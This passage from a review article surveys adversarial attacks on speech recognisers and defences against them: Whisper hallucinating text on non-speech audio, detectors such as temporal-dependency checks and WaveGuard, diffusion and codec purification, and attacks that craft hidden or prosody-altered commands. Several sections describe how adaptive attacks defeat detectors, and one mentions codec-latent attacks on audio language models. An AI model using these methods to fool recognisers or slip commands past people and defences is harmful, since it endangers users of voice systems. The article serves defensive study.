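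Natural errors also tend to make more sense. In the comments on Language Log's *Do STT systems have "intriguing properties"?* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman compared adversarial examples with human illusions and called the human ones "intelligible in a way that the machine illusions are not". A person might miss a quiet consonant in a noisy room, just as a recogniser might, but would not make the adversarial error of hearing a sentence about rats as "hey google".

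### Words for sounds that contain no speech

Some natural errors are just as strange as adversarial ones. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, after removing anything labelled as speech, singing or music. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". The researchers attribute these phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

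*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports higher rates for the same model. The model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone (the faint background sound of a quiet room), 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. The music figure may be slightly too high if some tracks contain singing, and Barański and colleagues left music out for that reason. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three rates are 100%.

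Whisper has a built-in filter that discards text when the model gives a high probability to its no-speech token. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that, with this filter on, Whisper still produced text for 44.25% of clips from one collection of everyday sounds, 76.08% from a collection of city sounds and 21.35% from another. The rates depend on the settings and the clips, including their length. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds, Whisper produced words for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions.

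Whisper can make confident errors without an adversary, probably because of its decoder. The decoder learned to produce fluent text, so it can give such text a high probability even when the sound contains little evidence of speech.

Barański and colleagues describe these sounds as "accidental" adversarial examples. They resemble fooling inputs, but the output comes mostly from a small stock of phrases, and ten phrases account for over half of the cases. Getting a particular sentence, such as Park's sentence about an apple, requires a search.

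It is hard to stop these errors without also losing real speech. Of the five versions of Whisper that Zolkepli compared, the one that least often produced words when there was no speech recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the model it was based on. Its developers had trained it on sounds without speech. Zolkepli also trained models on spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that they had to learn when those phrases were actually spoken. The best of these models produced words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

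### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

An accent or an echo is present throughout a recording, so a recogniser should transcribe the first half in much the same way whether or not it hears the rest. A perturbation fitted to the whole recording may not have this property. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, turned this idea into a detector:

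1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Cut the recording, for example in half, and transcribe the first part alone.
3. Take the beginning of the whole transcript, up to the length of the partial one.
4. Count the differences between the two texts, and flag the recording if there are too many.

The recogniser transcribed one ordinary recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, it transcribed the whole recording as "this is an adversarial example" but the first half as "thes on adequate". When the target was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", it transcribed the first half as "he goes cancer".

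The attacked version of DeepSpeech processes a recording in both directions, so its output for an early frame can depend on later sounds. Removing the second half of the recording therefore changes the calculation that the perturbation was fitted to. This probably explains much of the disagreement between the transcripts of the full and shortened recordings.

Yang and colleagues measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1. The detector's AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. Comparing the first four fifths of each recording instead of the first half raised the AUC to as high as 0.969.

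Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. Changing only the first half of a recording produced the target in 2% of cases, and joining two separately altered halves never did. A search that aimed at the right text for both the part and the whole did better, lowering the AUC to 0.607 when the search and the detector used the same cut. When the detector chose its cut at random, the AUC stayed between 0.785 and 0.889. They concluded that the detector resists adaptive attacks, meaning searches that take the defence into account.

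*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a second test of the same detector, prompted by suspicion about these numbers. The earlier search had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should always have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the original recording. A failure therefore suggested a fault in the search. The new attack was very similar in principle, but it simultaneously required the whole recording to produce the target and the first quarter, half and three quarters to produce matching beginnings of it.

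This attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time, even when the detector's cut was random. The median peak of the perturbation rose by about 12%, from 41 to 46 units on the 16-bit scale.

The detector had therefore measured a side effect of how people made perturbations in 2018. They optimised only for the transcript of the whole recording and left the transcripts of its parts to chance. The side effect disappeared once attacks optimised for the parts too. Any test that separates today's perturbations from speech could fail in the same way, because it measures how those perturbations were made. Unlike an accent, a perturbation can be adapted to a detector, because an attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search for a perturbation. A useful measure of a detector is how much larger or more noticeable an adaptive attack has to make the perturbation.

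### Does the transcript survive a change to the sound?

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were so fragile that faint random noise could destroy them, while ordinary speech remained recognisable. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector on this difference. It transcribes a recording x, applies a transformation g that should preserve the speech, transcribes g(x), and flags the recording if too many characters differ. They tried five transformations:

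- rounding every sample to one of 64 levels
- lowering the sampling rate and raising it again
- weakening very low and very high frequencies
- computing a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and rebuilding a waveform from it
- linear predictive coding (LPC), a method of compressing speech that imitates the vocal tract

LPC describes each sample as a weighted sum of the p samples before it, plus a remainder e:

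x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a_p x(n−p) + e(n)

The weights a represent the filter formed by the throat and mouth, and e represents the sound that enters it. Hussain and colleagues kept 20 weights for every 25-millisecond window and replaced e with random noise. The resulting audio keeps the vowels and consonants but loses the original voice's pitch.

All five transformations worked very well against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. On 100 recordings altered by Carlini and Wagner's method, each transformation had an AUC of at least 0.99. Universal perturbations were harder to detect, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.97, because they only garble the transcript and so there is no chosen sentence for the transformation to destroy.

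Hussain and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that required both x + δ and g(x + δ) to produce the target. The next table shows the average peak of the perturbation once the AUC had fallen below 0.5.

| Transformation | Peak, 16-bit units | Relative to the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (no detector) | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Weakened high and low frequencies | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding | 215 | −36.7 dB |
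| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

Filtering barely made the attack harder. With the last two transformations, the perturbation had to be about 27 and 30 times as large as it was without a detector. That is roughly a sixth of the recording's peak, which people would easily hear.

These two transformations discard much of the detail that a search for perturbations normally uses. Rebuilding a sound from a mel spectrogram requires estimating the exact timing of the waves, so only the part of a perturbation that changes the energy in the bands can survive reliably. To survive LPC, a perturbation has to change the description of the vocal tract. This somewhat limits the search's use of sounds unlike speech, although nobody asked listeners whether the louder perturbations sounded more like words.

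The results come from one attack with 5,000 steps and fixed settings. A better attack might need a smaller perturbation, as happened with Yang and colleagues' detector. The results are still stronger evidence than an AUC on old attacks, because they measure how large a perturbation the attacker needs.

False alarms are a separate problem. If one command in 100,000 is adversarial and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary commands, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack. Hussain and colleagues recognise that the false-alarm rate must be extremely low, and their detector caught most altered recordings without any false alarms when tested against targeted attacks that were not designed to evade it. But a test with no false alarms in 100 recordings is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

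The rate could also be higher for people whose speech the recogniser already transcribes poorly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, lowering the sampling rate nearly quadrupled the error rate on ordinary LibriSpeech recordings. The recogniser may only just transcribe speech with a strong accent or a noisy background correctly, so a small change to the recording could alter that transcript too. None of these detectors seems to have been tested on such speech.

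### Unusual activations

A detector can also look inside the recogniser. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, recorded the activations of one layer for several hundred ordinary clips, 800 in the case of DeepSpeech. They then tested a new recording as follows:

1. For each unit in the layer, find the share of ordinary clips that activated it at least as strongly as the new recording does. This share is the unit's p-value.
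2. Sort the units by p-value, with the most unusual ones at the top.
3. For every k, calculate k · ln(1/p_k), where p_k is the k-th smallest p-value.
4. Use the highest of these values as the recording's score.

The score is high when many units are unusually active together. For an ordinary recording and a layer of 2,000 units, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is about 740. If 1,000 of the units have p-values of 0.05 or less, the score is at least about 3,000. Sorting the units by p-value avoids checking all 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, because the most unusual group always consists of the k units with the smallest p-values, for some k.

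For Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the best layer gave an AUC of 0.973 on Common Voice and 0.982 on LibriSpeech. Results from other layers varied widely, and one had an AUC of 0.038, meaning that altered recordings almost always looked less unusual than ordinary ones at that layer. The same layer was best for both collections, so luck is a less likely explanation, but a user would have to know in advance which layer to use.

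On Lingvo, with Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations, the best of four layers reached only 0.755 and the others were near 0.5. The recogniser and the attack both changed, so we can't tell which was responsible. Akinwande and colleagues describe how an adaptive attack might keep the activations ordinary and argue that it would be very slow, but they did not try it. There is reason to doubt this, because gradient searches have already produced model metamers, which here are noises with nearly the same activations as a real recording at a chosen stage.

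### Rebuilding the recording

A system can try to remove the perturbation from a suspicious recording before passing it to the recogniser, instead of rejecting the recording. *De-AntiFake* (2025) divides these purification methods into those that transform the sound, such as by filtering or compressing it, and those that rebuild it with a generative model. A generative model trained on speech should restore what is typical of speech and leave out patterns that were not in its training data.

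AudioPure, a method from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean sound from noise in many small steps. It begins by mixing the recording x with random noise z:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where a is slightly below 1. The noise covers the faint perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. With more steps, it adds and removes more noise.

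Wu and colleagues tested the AudioPure defence on spoken digits with an adaptive attack that passed its gradients through the whole process. The attack could change each audio sample by at most 0.002 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. After 100 search steps, the undefended classifier was right 1% of the time, an adversarially trained one 71%, and the classifier with AudioPure 84%. Accuracy was also 1% with simple filters or smoothing. On unaltered digits, AudioPure lowered accuracy from 100% to 97%.

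The amount of noise has to suit the size of the perturbation. This table gives the classifier's accuracy under a shorter adaptive attack of ten search steps:

| Largest change allowed | No purification | 1 diffusion step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

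One step is enough for the smallest perturbations but does not work against the largest. Ten steps remove so much of the original speech that the model sometimes rebuilds the wrong digit.

Ten digits are an easy case for purification, because a generator that has learned only digits will turn nearly anything into one of them. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) mentions a later method, WavePurifier, that handles longer utterances. It also points out that rebuilding speech for a recogniser can erase the subtle traces that reveal a synthetic voice. Purification is unlikely to help against inputs made through a vocoder, because they already have the form that a speech generator would give them.

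### Neural codecs and the choice of attack

A codec compresses sound for storage or transmission and then reconstructs it. In a neural codec, an encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, which the codec approximates using a series of codebooks, or fixed lists of entries. It picks the entry closest to the original from the first codebook, the entry closest to the remainder from the second, and so on. For a single number, 7.3, it would pick 5 from a codebook with the entries 0, 5 and 10, leaving 2.3. It would then pick 2 from a codebook with −2, 0 and 2, and so store 7. If a perturbation changed the number to 7.2, the codec would still store 7 and the change would be lost, but a third codebook with steps of 0.1 would preserve it.

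Prescott and colleagues tested whether this rounding protects recognisers. They made untargeted perturbations, limited to ε = 0.001, using only the recogniser's gradient. They then passed the altered recordings through several codecs at similar compression rates, except for MP3, which used nearly twice as much data.

| Codec | Whisper, WER | wav2vec 2.0, WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
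| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.94% | 5.17% |

Mimi removed almost nine tenths of the errors that the attack had added to Whisper's usual error rate of 5.25%. MP3 and Opus also helped Whisper, but they made wav2vec 2.0 less accurate because, at this bitrate, they damaged the speech more than the perturbation did.

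An intermediate number of codebooks seemed to work best. With very few, the codec lost too much speech, and with many it preserved more of the perturbation. Choosing the number of diffusion steps in AudioPure involves the same compromise.

To check the result, Prescott and colleagues needed an attack that took the codec into account. Choosing the nearest entry is a problem for gradient methods because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the choice, so the gradient is zero. A common solution is to keep the codec in place but calculate the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. With this attack and a limit of 0.005, Whisper's WER with the three neural codecs was only about 7%.

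That number is suspicious because the attack was designed to account for the codec and could make changes five times as large, yet it caused fewer errors than the attack that was not. It was tested on half as many recordings, but poor gradients are the more likely reason. Prescott and colleagues found that it had made little progress on its own objective.

A later attack modelled the codec's rounding. During the search, it replaced the nearest codebook entry with a weighted mixture of nearby entries, so that the search could follow a gradient. The finished recordings then went through the real codec, which uses only the nearest entry. This attack caused far more errors at low and middle numbers of codebooks and largely removed the apparent best setting. In many cases, though not for DAC with Whisper, the WER now fell or stayed level as the number of codebooks increased.

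The best setting's result had therefore depended on the attack ignoring the codec. Even the stronger attack is not the strongest possible, since Prescott and colleagues used the same schedule for every codec and did not tune it. All their attacks were untargeted. Making the recogniser output a chosen sentence despite the codec may be harder, but they left that to future work.

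## How can generated inputs be kept close to real speech?

A search for adversarial inputs can use the same kind of speech generator as purification, so that every sound it tests already resembles speech. Some researchers do this to hear what a recogniser responds to, because they can learn very little from static. Others want to know whether recognisers still fail when the input sounds like an ordinary person talking, since a defence against static would not help against such inputs.

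Speech priors differ in how tightly they restrict the search. Penalties make the search less likely to choose some sounds but don't rule any out. A search through the latent code of an autoencoder or codec can reach only sounds the decoder can produce. Other searches change features that a network has learned from large amounts of speech, and the strictest searches change only the pitch and rhythm of a fixed sentence.

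### Penalties on roughness and high frequencies

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, add two penalties to their search:

TV(z) = the average of ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖² over all neighbouring frames

HF(x) = energy above 6,000 Hz / total energy

Here z_t is the list of features for frame t. TV (total variation) is high when the features jump from one frame to the next, and HF is high when the sound hisses.

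Suppose the energy in one mel band is 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 in successive frames, like the isolated bright cells that Soomro and colleagues found in their free search. The squared jumps between frames add up to 200. If the energy instead climbs to 10 and falls back in steps of 2, they add up to 40. The penalty therefore favours the gradual rise and fall, which looks more like a vowel.

But neither penalty is specific to speech. A low, steady hum scores almost zero on both, while the burst of a "t" and the hiss of an "s" are penalised even in a real recording. Liao and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each penalty by its value for the original recording, so sharp consonants add less to the penalty in a sentence that already has many of them.

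A penalty also allows the search to change the input in any direction. If an abrupt change lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty, the search will still make it.

### Which directions can a generator reach?

A generator G removes directions altogether. It builds a sound from a code z, so x = G(z), and a small change δz to the code changes the sound by

δx ≈ J_G δz

where J_G, the Jacobian, is a matrix with one row per audio sample and one column per number in the code. Each column shows how the whole waveform responds when one number changes. The product J_G δz is a weighted sum of the columns, so a small step can move the sound only in directions that such sums produce. These directions make up the column space of J_G.

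When a sound has three samples and its code is a single number whose column is (1, 2, 2), the search can change the sound only by multiples of (1, 2, 2). It can't raise the third sample alone. If following the waveform gradient would change the sound by (0, 0, 3), the closest available change is about (0.67, 1.33, 1.33).

If a generator turns a code of 64 numbers into a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, the column space has at most 64 dimensions. A random perturbation spreads its energy evenly over all 16,000 dimensions on average, so only 64/16,000, or 0.4%, of its energy lies in directions that the generator can produce. Keeping only that part would make the perturbation 24 dB quieter.

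The search itself follows the gradient with respect to the code, which the chain rule gives as

∇_z S = J_Gᵀ ∇ₓS

This product removes any part of the waveform gradient outside the column space. This is why the decoder in the 2019 experiment on 35 words produced formant-like stripes, while the free search changed scattered cells.

If the 64 directions were random, the 2016 theorem on restricted searches suggests that a perturbation would have to be about √(16,000/64), or 16, times longer to fool the recogniser. But the real factor may be much smaller, because a good speech generator's directions are the ones in which speech varies, and a recogniser has to respond to many of them to tell words apart.

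The restriction also applies only to small steps. J_G changes as z changes, so a series of steps follows a curved surface and can end far from the original sound. Some codes along the way may be unlike the code of any real recording, and the decoder's output for such codes was never checked during training.

Finally, many generators have codes too long for the counting argument to rule anything out. WavLM-Large, which Liao and colleagues use to extract features, outputs 1,024 numbers every 20 milliseconds, or 51,200 per second, over three times the number of audio samples. If the results still sound like speech, the reason must be how the generator responds to its code and how far the search may move.

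### Checking that the words survive

A small waveform perturbation nearly always leaves the spoken words intact. A generator, however, rebuilds every sample, so a modest change to its latent code could turn "yes" into a clear "no". A recogniser that then outputs "no" is right, but the experiment counts it as fooled. The generator may also garble the speech, and a word error rate of 80% is little evidence that the recogniser was fooled if people get 80% of the words wrong too.

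The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is not useful for a rebuilt waveform, so many researchers report NISQA scores instead. NISQA is a network that predicts, from the sound alone, how people would rate its quality on a scale from 1 to 5. NISQA doesn't measure whether the right words are still there, so people have to write down what they hear.

*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) reports an early listening test with 27 listeners. They made errors in only 1.5% of words, but 27% of them heard background ticks that made them suspect the audio was synthetic.

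### Latent codes of autoencoders and codecs

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, present AudioShield, a tool that is meant to stop eavesdroppers from transcribing calls automatically while the person at the other end still understands them. It uses VITS, a speech synthesiser that also has an encoder for recorded sound, and adds a perturbation to the code:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ), with every number in δ between −τ and τ

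E is the encoder and D is the decoder. The same δ has to work for every recording so that the tool can run during a call. Jin and colleagues optimised δ to make DeepSpeech 2, an open recogniser, output a fixed phrase such as "open the door". They then tested δ on other recognisers, counting any serious error as a success.

With τ at 0.5, the word error rates of four commercial services rose from 2.6–4.1% to 83–90%. For example, one service transcribed "one season, they might do well" as "most of the time".

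Sound quality also fell, from an average NISQA score of 3.99 for the original recordings to 2.45 for the altered ones. Speech rebuilt by VITS scored 3.84 in a comparison of autoencoders, so most of the loss comes from the perturbation and not from rebuilding the speech. With τ at 0.6, the score fell to 1.72. Jin and colleagues conclude that changes to the latent codes need a bound.

They also offer a mathematical guarantee. If the decoder's output never changes by more than a times the change in its code, then

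P(no sample differs by more than r) ≥ 1 − min(1, a²τ/r²)

This guarantee is very weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, two samples can never differ by more than 2, so for r = 2 the true probability is 1. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives 1 − a²/8, which reaches zero when a is about 2.8, so it provides no guarantee for any larger a. Even a strong guarantee about the samples would not show that the result sounds like speech.

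In a listening test, 49 people rated the quality of AudioShield's output 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.16 to 1.56 for three universal perturbations added directly to the waveform. This is a clear improvement, but the test did not include transcription, which is the most important test for a tool that has to keep calls understandable.

Another result suggests that these sounds are not ordinary speech. Jin and colleagues passed the altered audio through the same autoencoder again to see whether an eavesdropper could remove the perturbation this way. The output was unintelligible to people and had a NISQA score of 2.03. Jin and colleagues suspect that the encoder can't encode the altered audio accurately. If so, the decoder had produced sounds outside the range of speech that its own encoder handles, which means that a speech decoder can produce sounds that are not speech.

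Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, alter the codes that DAC, a neural codec, produces before rounding them to codebook entries. They train a second network to take a recording's code and a target word and output the change δ in a single pass, which takes about 7 milliseconds. No number in δ may exceed 2 in size, and no number in the final code may exceed 5. They chose these limits to keep the gradients stable, not to keep the sound natural, although their loss also penalises large changes.

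Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the method on the 35 words of Speech Commands, using a classifier that correctly identified 98.37% of unaltered clips. The classifier returned a wrong word for 96.58% of the altered clips and the attacker's chosen word for 77.65%. A comparable network that adds its perturbation to the waveform produced the chosen word in 93.56% of cases. They suggest that individual speech sounds in a one-second clip are harder to change through the code.

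They report no quality scores and no listening test. An offset of 2 is large when the limit for the whole code is 5, and a generator might change or destroy the word under these conditions. The success rates show that the classifier's output changed, but not how often it was wrong about what a person would hear.

### Speech features and a vocoder

Liao and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that an input can keep its words, sound like natural speech and still cause many errors. Their encoder, WavLM, computes the features, and a vocoder called HiFi-GAN turns them back into sound. The search changes the features and leaves the weights of both networks fixed:

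x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

The norms cover all the features of the recording. A limit of 0.1 means that δ can have at most one hundredth of the features' energy, like an SNR of 20 dB measured on features instead of sound. Within this limit, 50 gradient steps lower the probability that Whisper-small gives to the correct transcript, while penalties on roughness and high frequencies reduce artefacts.

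Liao and colleagues made all their adversarial inputs for the ordinary Whisper-small and then ran the same files through defended versions. Four of these versions had gone through different kinds of adversarial training, in which the model learns to transcribe perturbed recordings correctly. Others processed the sound before transcribing it. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
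|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% | 6.76% | 6.17% |
| Basic gradient search on the waveform | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% | 15.47% | 8.38% |
| Gradient search designed to transfer | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% | 55.36% | 42.38% |
| Segment that mutes Whisper | 99.52% | 5.94–6.11% | 7.62% | 6.80% |
| Search in speech features | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% | 57.03% | 70.86% |

The waveform attacks lost most of their effect on the adversarially trained models, while the feature search lost very little. The feature search's lead was smaller with WaveGuard's processing, where it caused only slightly more errors than the best waveform search.

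The comparison is also limited because none of the attacks used the gradients of a defended model. The low figures in the third column therefore show that adversarially trained models withstand waveform perturbations made for the original model, but not whether they withstand those made for the trained model. Adversarial training on waveform perturbations evidently did not prepare the models for changes made through a vocoder.

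Sound quality does not explain the difference. For each attack, Liao and colleagues picked the most damaging settings that kept three automatic quality scores at 2.5 or above. The waveform attacks could therefore degrade the sound more than the feature search did. The feature search's NISQA score was 3.53, compared with 3.71 for the clean recordings, and the other two scores fell by similar amounts.

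The vocoder alone does not cause the errors. With only the attack term removed from the objective, Whisper's word error rate was only 6.6%. Another useful control would be a random change to the features, the same size as the attack's, which would show how much the direction of the change matters.

Giving the penalties a little less weight made the attack slightly stronger, as expected, but removing them entirely weakened it, lowering the word error rate, and also reduced the quality. Liao and colleagues think that the penalties steer the search towards changes that the vocoder can render well. Similarly, in 2019, the search through a decoder reached higher activations than the free search.

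Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals when they heard the two together. When they heard altered recordings alone, they noticed no distortion in 92%. Their transcripts of the altered speech had a word error rate of 5.47%, compared with 75.43% for Whisper-small.

A gap that large shows that the original words survived. The evidence that people notice nothing is weaker, because the panel had only ten people, and asking them whether they perceive a difference is less demanding than an ABX test.

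The altered recordings also caused errors in models that the search had not used. The word error rate was 52.96% for a large Whisper model, 42.12% for a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and 39.80% for one based on HuBERT. By contrast, the waveform perturbations that Xie and colleagues made for other recognisers hardly affected Whisper-small. One explanation is that the features describe properties of speech that many recognisers rely on, so a change that causes errors in one model also causes them in others.

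Playing the altered speech through a loudspeaker and recording it with smartphones did not weaken its effect on the recogniser. In a test with 100 sentences from three speakers, the word error rate was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for altered speech. A loudspeaker must reproduce speech reasonably well to be useful, so it has a good chance of reproducing a change that takes the form of speech.

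### Changing only how a sentence is spoken

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *SMACK*, leave the words and the speaker's general tone of voice alone and search only over prosody, meaning the pitch, rhythm and loudness of speech. Their synthesiser builds a sound

x′ = G(t₀, x₀, p)

from the text t₀ of the original sentence, the original recording x₀ and a list of numbers p that controls the prosody in each frame. Only p changes. Lengthening one vowel shifts every later sample, so the waveform can change enormously while the sentence stays the same.

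The method needs only the recogniser's transcripts, not its weights. A genetic algorithm first tries many versions of p, including longer and shorter ones, and keeps and recombines the best. A second stage estimates a gradient from K small random changes u₁ to u_K:

∇_p L ≈ (1/σK) · Σ L(p + σu_k) · u_k

The search weights each random change by the loss L it produced. The weighted sum points roughly in the direction that increases the loss, so the search moves the opposite way. The loss combines a term for the NISQA score with the distance between the current and chosen transcripts, which is measured partly by how similar their phonemes are.

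Yu and colleagues attacked five recognisers, three of them commercial, using 500 recordings with five chosen transcripts each. On average, 84.9% of attempts produced exactly the chosen transcript. Each success took about 1,157 queries, compared with about 9,620 for an attack that added noise to the waveform.

The errors partly resembled those people make, since attempts succeeded more often when the original and chosen sentences shared more phonemes, especially stressed ones. But the search also turned "Like who" into "What's wrong", two phrases that no listener would confuse.

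Surprisingly, prosody alone can do this, but the restriction to prosody may be looser than it sounds. Yu and colleagues set no fixed limit on the values in p, so the search could make the synthesiser speak in ways no person would. The NISQA term is the main check on this, but because the search optimised that score, its average of 3.31 is weak evidence of quality.

The listening test is more convincing. After an attention check, 168 people transcribed four clips of each kind and rated them from 1 to 5.

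| Clips | Listeners' word error rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 2.15% | 3.77 |
| Altered prosody | 4.68% | 3.58 |
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 18.8% | 1.89 |

People understood the altered sentences almost as well as the originals. But each row has only four clips, so the exact numbers depend heavily on the choice of clips. The last row in particular may not be typical of Carlini and Wagner's method, because its perturbations varied widely in size.

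Yu and colleagues also used prosody to make speaker-identification systems confuse one person with another. In a later comparison on that task, reported in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), 45 volunteers gave clips made with SMACK an average rating of 4.61 and clips made with the paper's own method 5.39, so limiting a search to prosody does not guarantee the most natural result.

The detector that compares part of a recording with the whole barely distinguished altered prosody from ordinary speech, with an AUC of 0.534, compared with 0.92 for waveform perturbations with the same target sentences. AudioShield was much easier to detect than altered prosody, so working in a latent code did not in itself remove the traces this detector relies on. When the detector used half of each recording, its AUC was 0.74 for AudioShield and between 0.76 and 0.81 for the three universal waveform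 perturbations.

### A speech synthesiser can produce sounds that people do not understand

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, use a synthesiser for the opposite purpose. They want a command that recognisers understand and people do not, as in the hidden voice commands of 2016. Their synthesiser, Tacotron 2, turns text into a list of linguistic features e, then into a mel spectrogram D(e), and a vocoder makes the sound. The search looks for a change δ that

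maximises ‖B(D(e + δ)) − D(e)‖², while the recogniser still outputs the command

where no number in δ may exceed a set limit. B is a blurring step that weakens the low frequencies and adds noise to the spectrogram.

With the settings used for the listening test, the search succeeded in 44 of 48 attempts across four commercial recognisers. Twenty people then transcribed 32 of the sounds and rated them from 0 (completely incomprehensible) to 4 (completely understandable).

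| Listeners | Average rating, 0–4 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 native speakers of English | 1.70 | 55% |
| 15 other listeners | 0.77 | 88% |
| All | 1.0 | 80% |

Most listeners were not native speakers, so the sounds seemed less intelligible than they would to many users. The blurring also makes the synthesiser hard to judge, because it takes the spectrogram outside the range the synthesiser would produce.

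Cheng and colleagues used five further examples to separate the effects of blurring and of changing the linguistic features. Blurring alone gave an average rating of 3.03. Changing the features alone gave 2.09, about the level at which people understand some parts. So a slight change to the synthesiser's input was enough to produce speech that people could only partly follow, although the recognisers still transcribed it as the intended command.

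Liao and colleagues also added a bounded change to the features of a speech generator, but listeners understood nearly every word. The bounds, networks and objectives differ between the studies. A search that rewards distance from the original speech finds the worst sounds the generator can make within the limit. The generator determines which sounds the search can reach, and the objective and the bound determine which of those it finds.

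### Perturbations that sound like birdsong

A prior can also apply to the added sound alone. Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, trained a network G to produce chirping that changes a classifier's answer. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell real examples from generated ones while G learns to fool it:

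min over G, max over D: E[log D(v)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] + α · E[L(x + G(z), t)]

Here v is a real recording of birds, z is random, and L is the classifier's loss for the chosen word t. The first two terms make the sound resemble birdsong. The last term, weighted by α, makes the classifier output t when someone says the original word over the sound.

The generated birdsong made a 12-label classifier return "stop" for a clip of "yes" and a clip of "no". All 25 listeners still wrote down the original words. Six mentioned birds in the background, and nobody found the clips suspicious.

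The birdsong is a natural sound, but it is not speech and nothing in it resembles the word "stop". People accept it because birds often sing while someone is talking. The approach could work with any everyday sound if there are enough recordings of it, and the perturbation can be much louder than one meant to be inaudible.

Two clips are a small sample, however, and Yakura and colleagues do not report how often the classifier fails with ordinary birdsong at the same volume. If it often does, the search could not have added much.

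### Different constraints find different errors

Let M be the set of sounds that a constrained search can reach. M is only a part of the set of all waveforms, so

the highest score in M ≤ the highest score over all waveforms

A constraint can therefore exclude errors from a search but can't add any to the recogniser.

The excluded errors remain in the recogniser, and a defence against one kind of change may not stop another. For example, neural codecs remove much of an ordinary perturbation to the waveform but preserve changes made to their own latent code. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes using such changes to attack language models that take sound as input. A comparison at equal SNR confirmed that the difference was due to where the change was made.

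The kind of constraint also affects which errors the search finds. An unconstrained search finds inputs that sound like static, while a search that varies only prosody mostly finds cases where the recogniser confuses sentences that share sounds.

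## Does robust training make a model's errors sound more like speech?

Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself, whereas a speech prior only restricts the search for adversarial inputs. Throughout training, recordings are altered to fool the current version of the model, which is then trained on them with their correct labels. The hope is that any sound that still fools the trained model would also mislead a person.

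Sun, Yeh and colleagues used an early form of this method in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018). They made each perturbation with a single step along the signs of the loss gradient and added the perturbed examples to the training data. They wanted to improve recognition across noise and different recording channels, not security. Combined with a technique in which one network learns from another, the method lowered the word error rate by a relative 23% on one collection of noisy speech.

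### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on recordings. Adversarial training replaces each recording's loss with the highest loss that a limited perturbation can cause:

minimise over θ: the average over recordings of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

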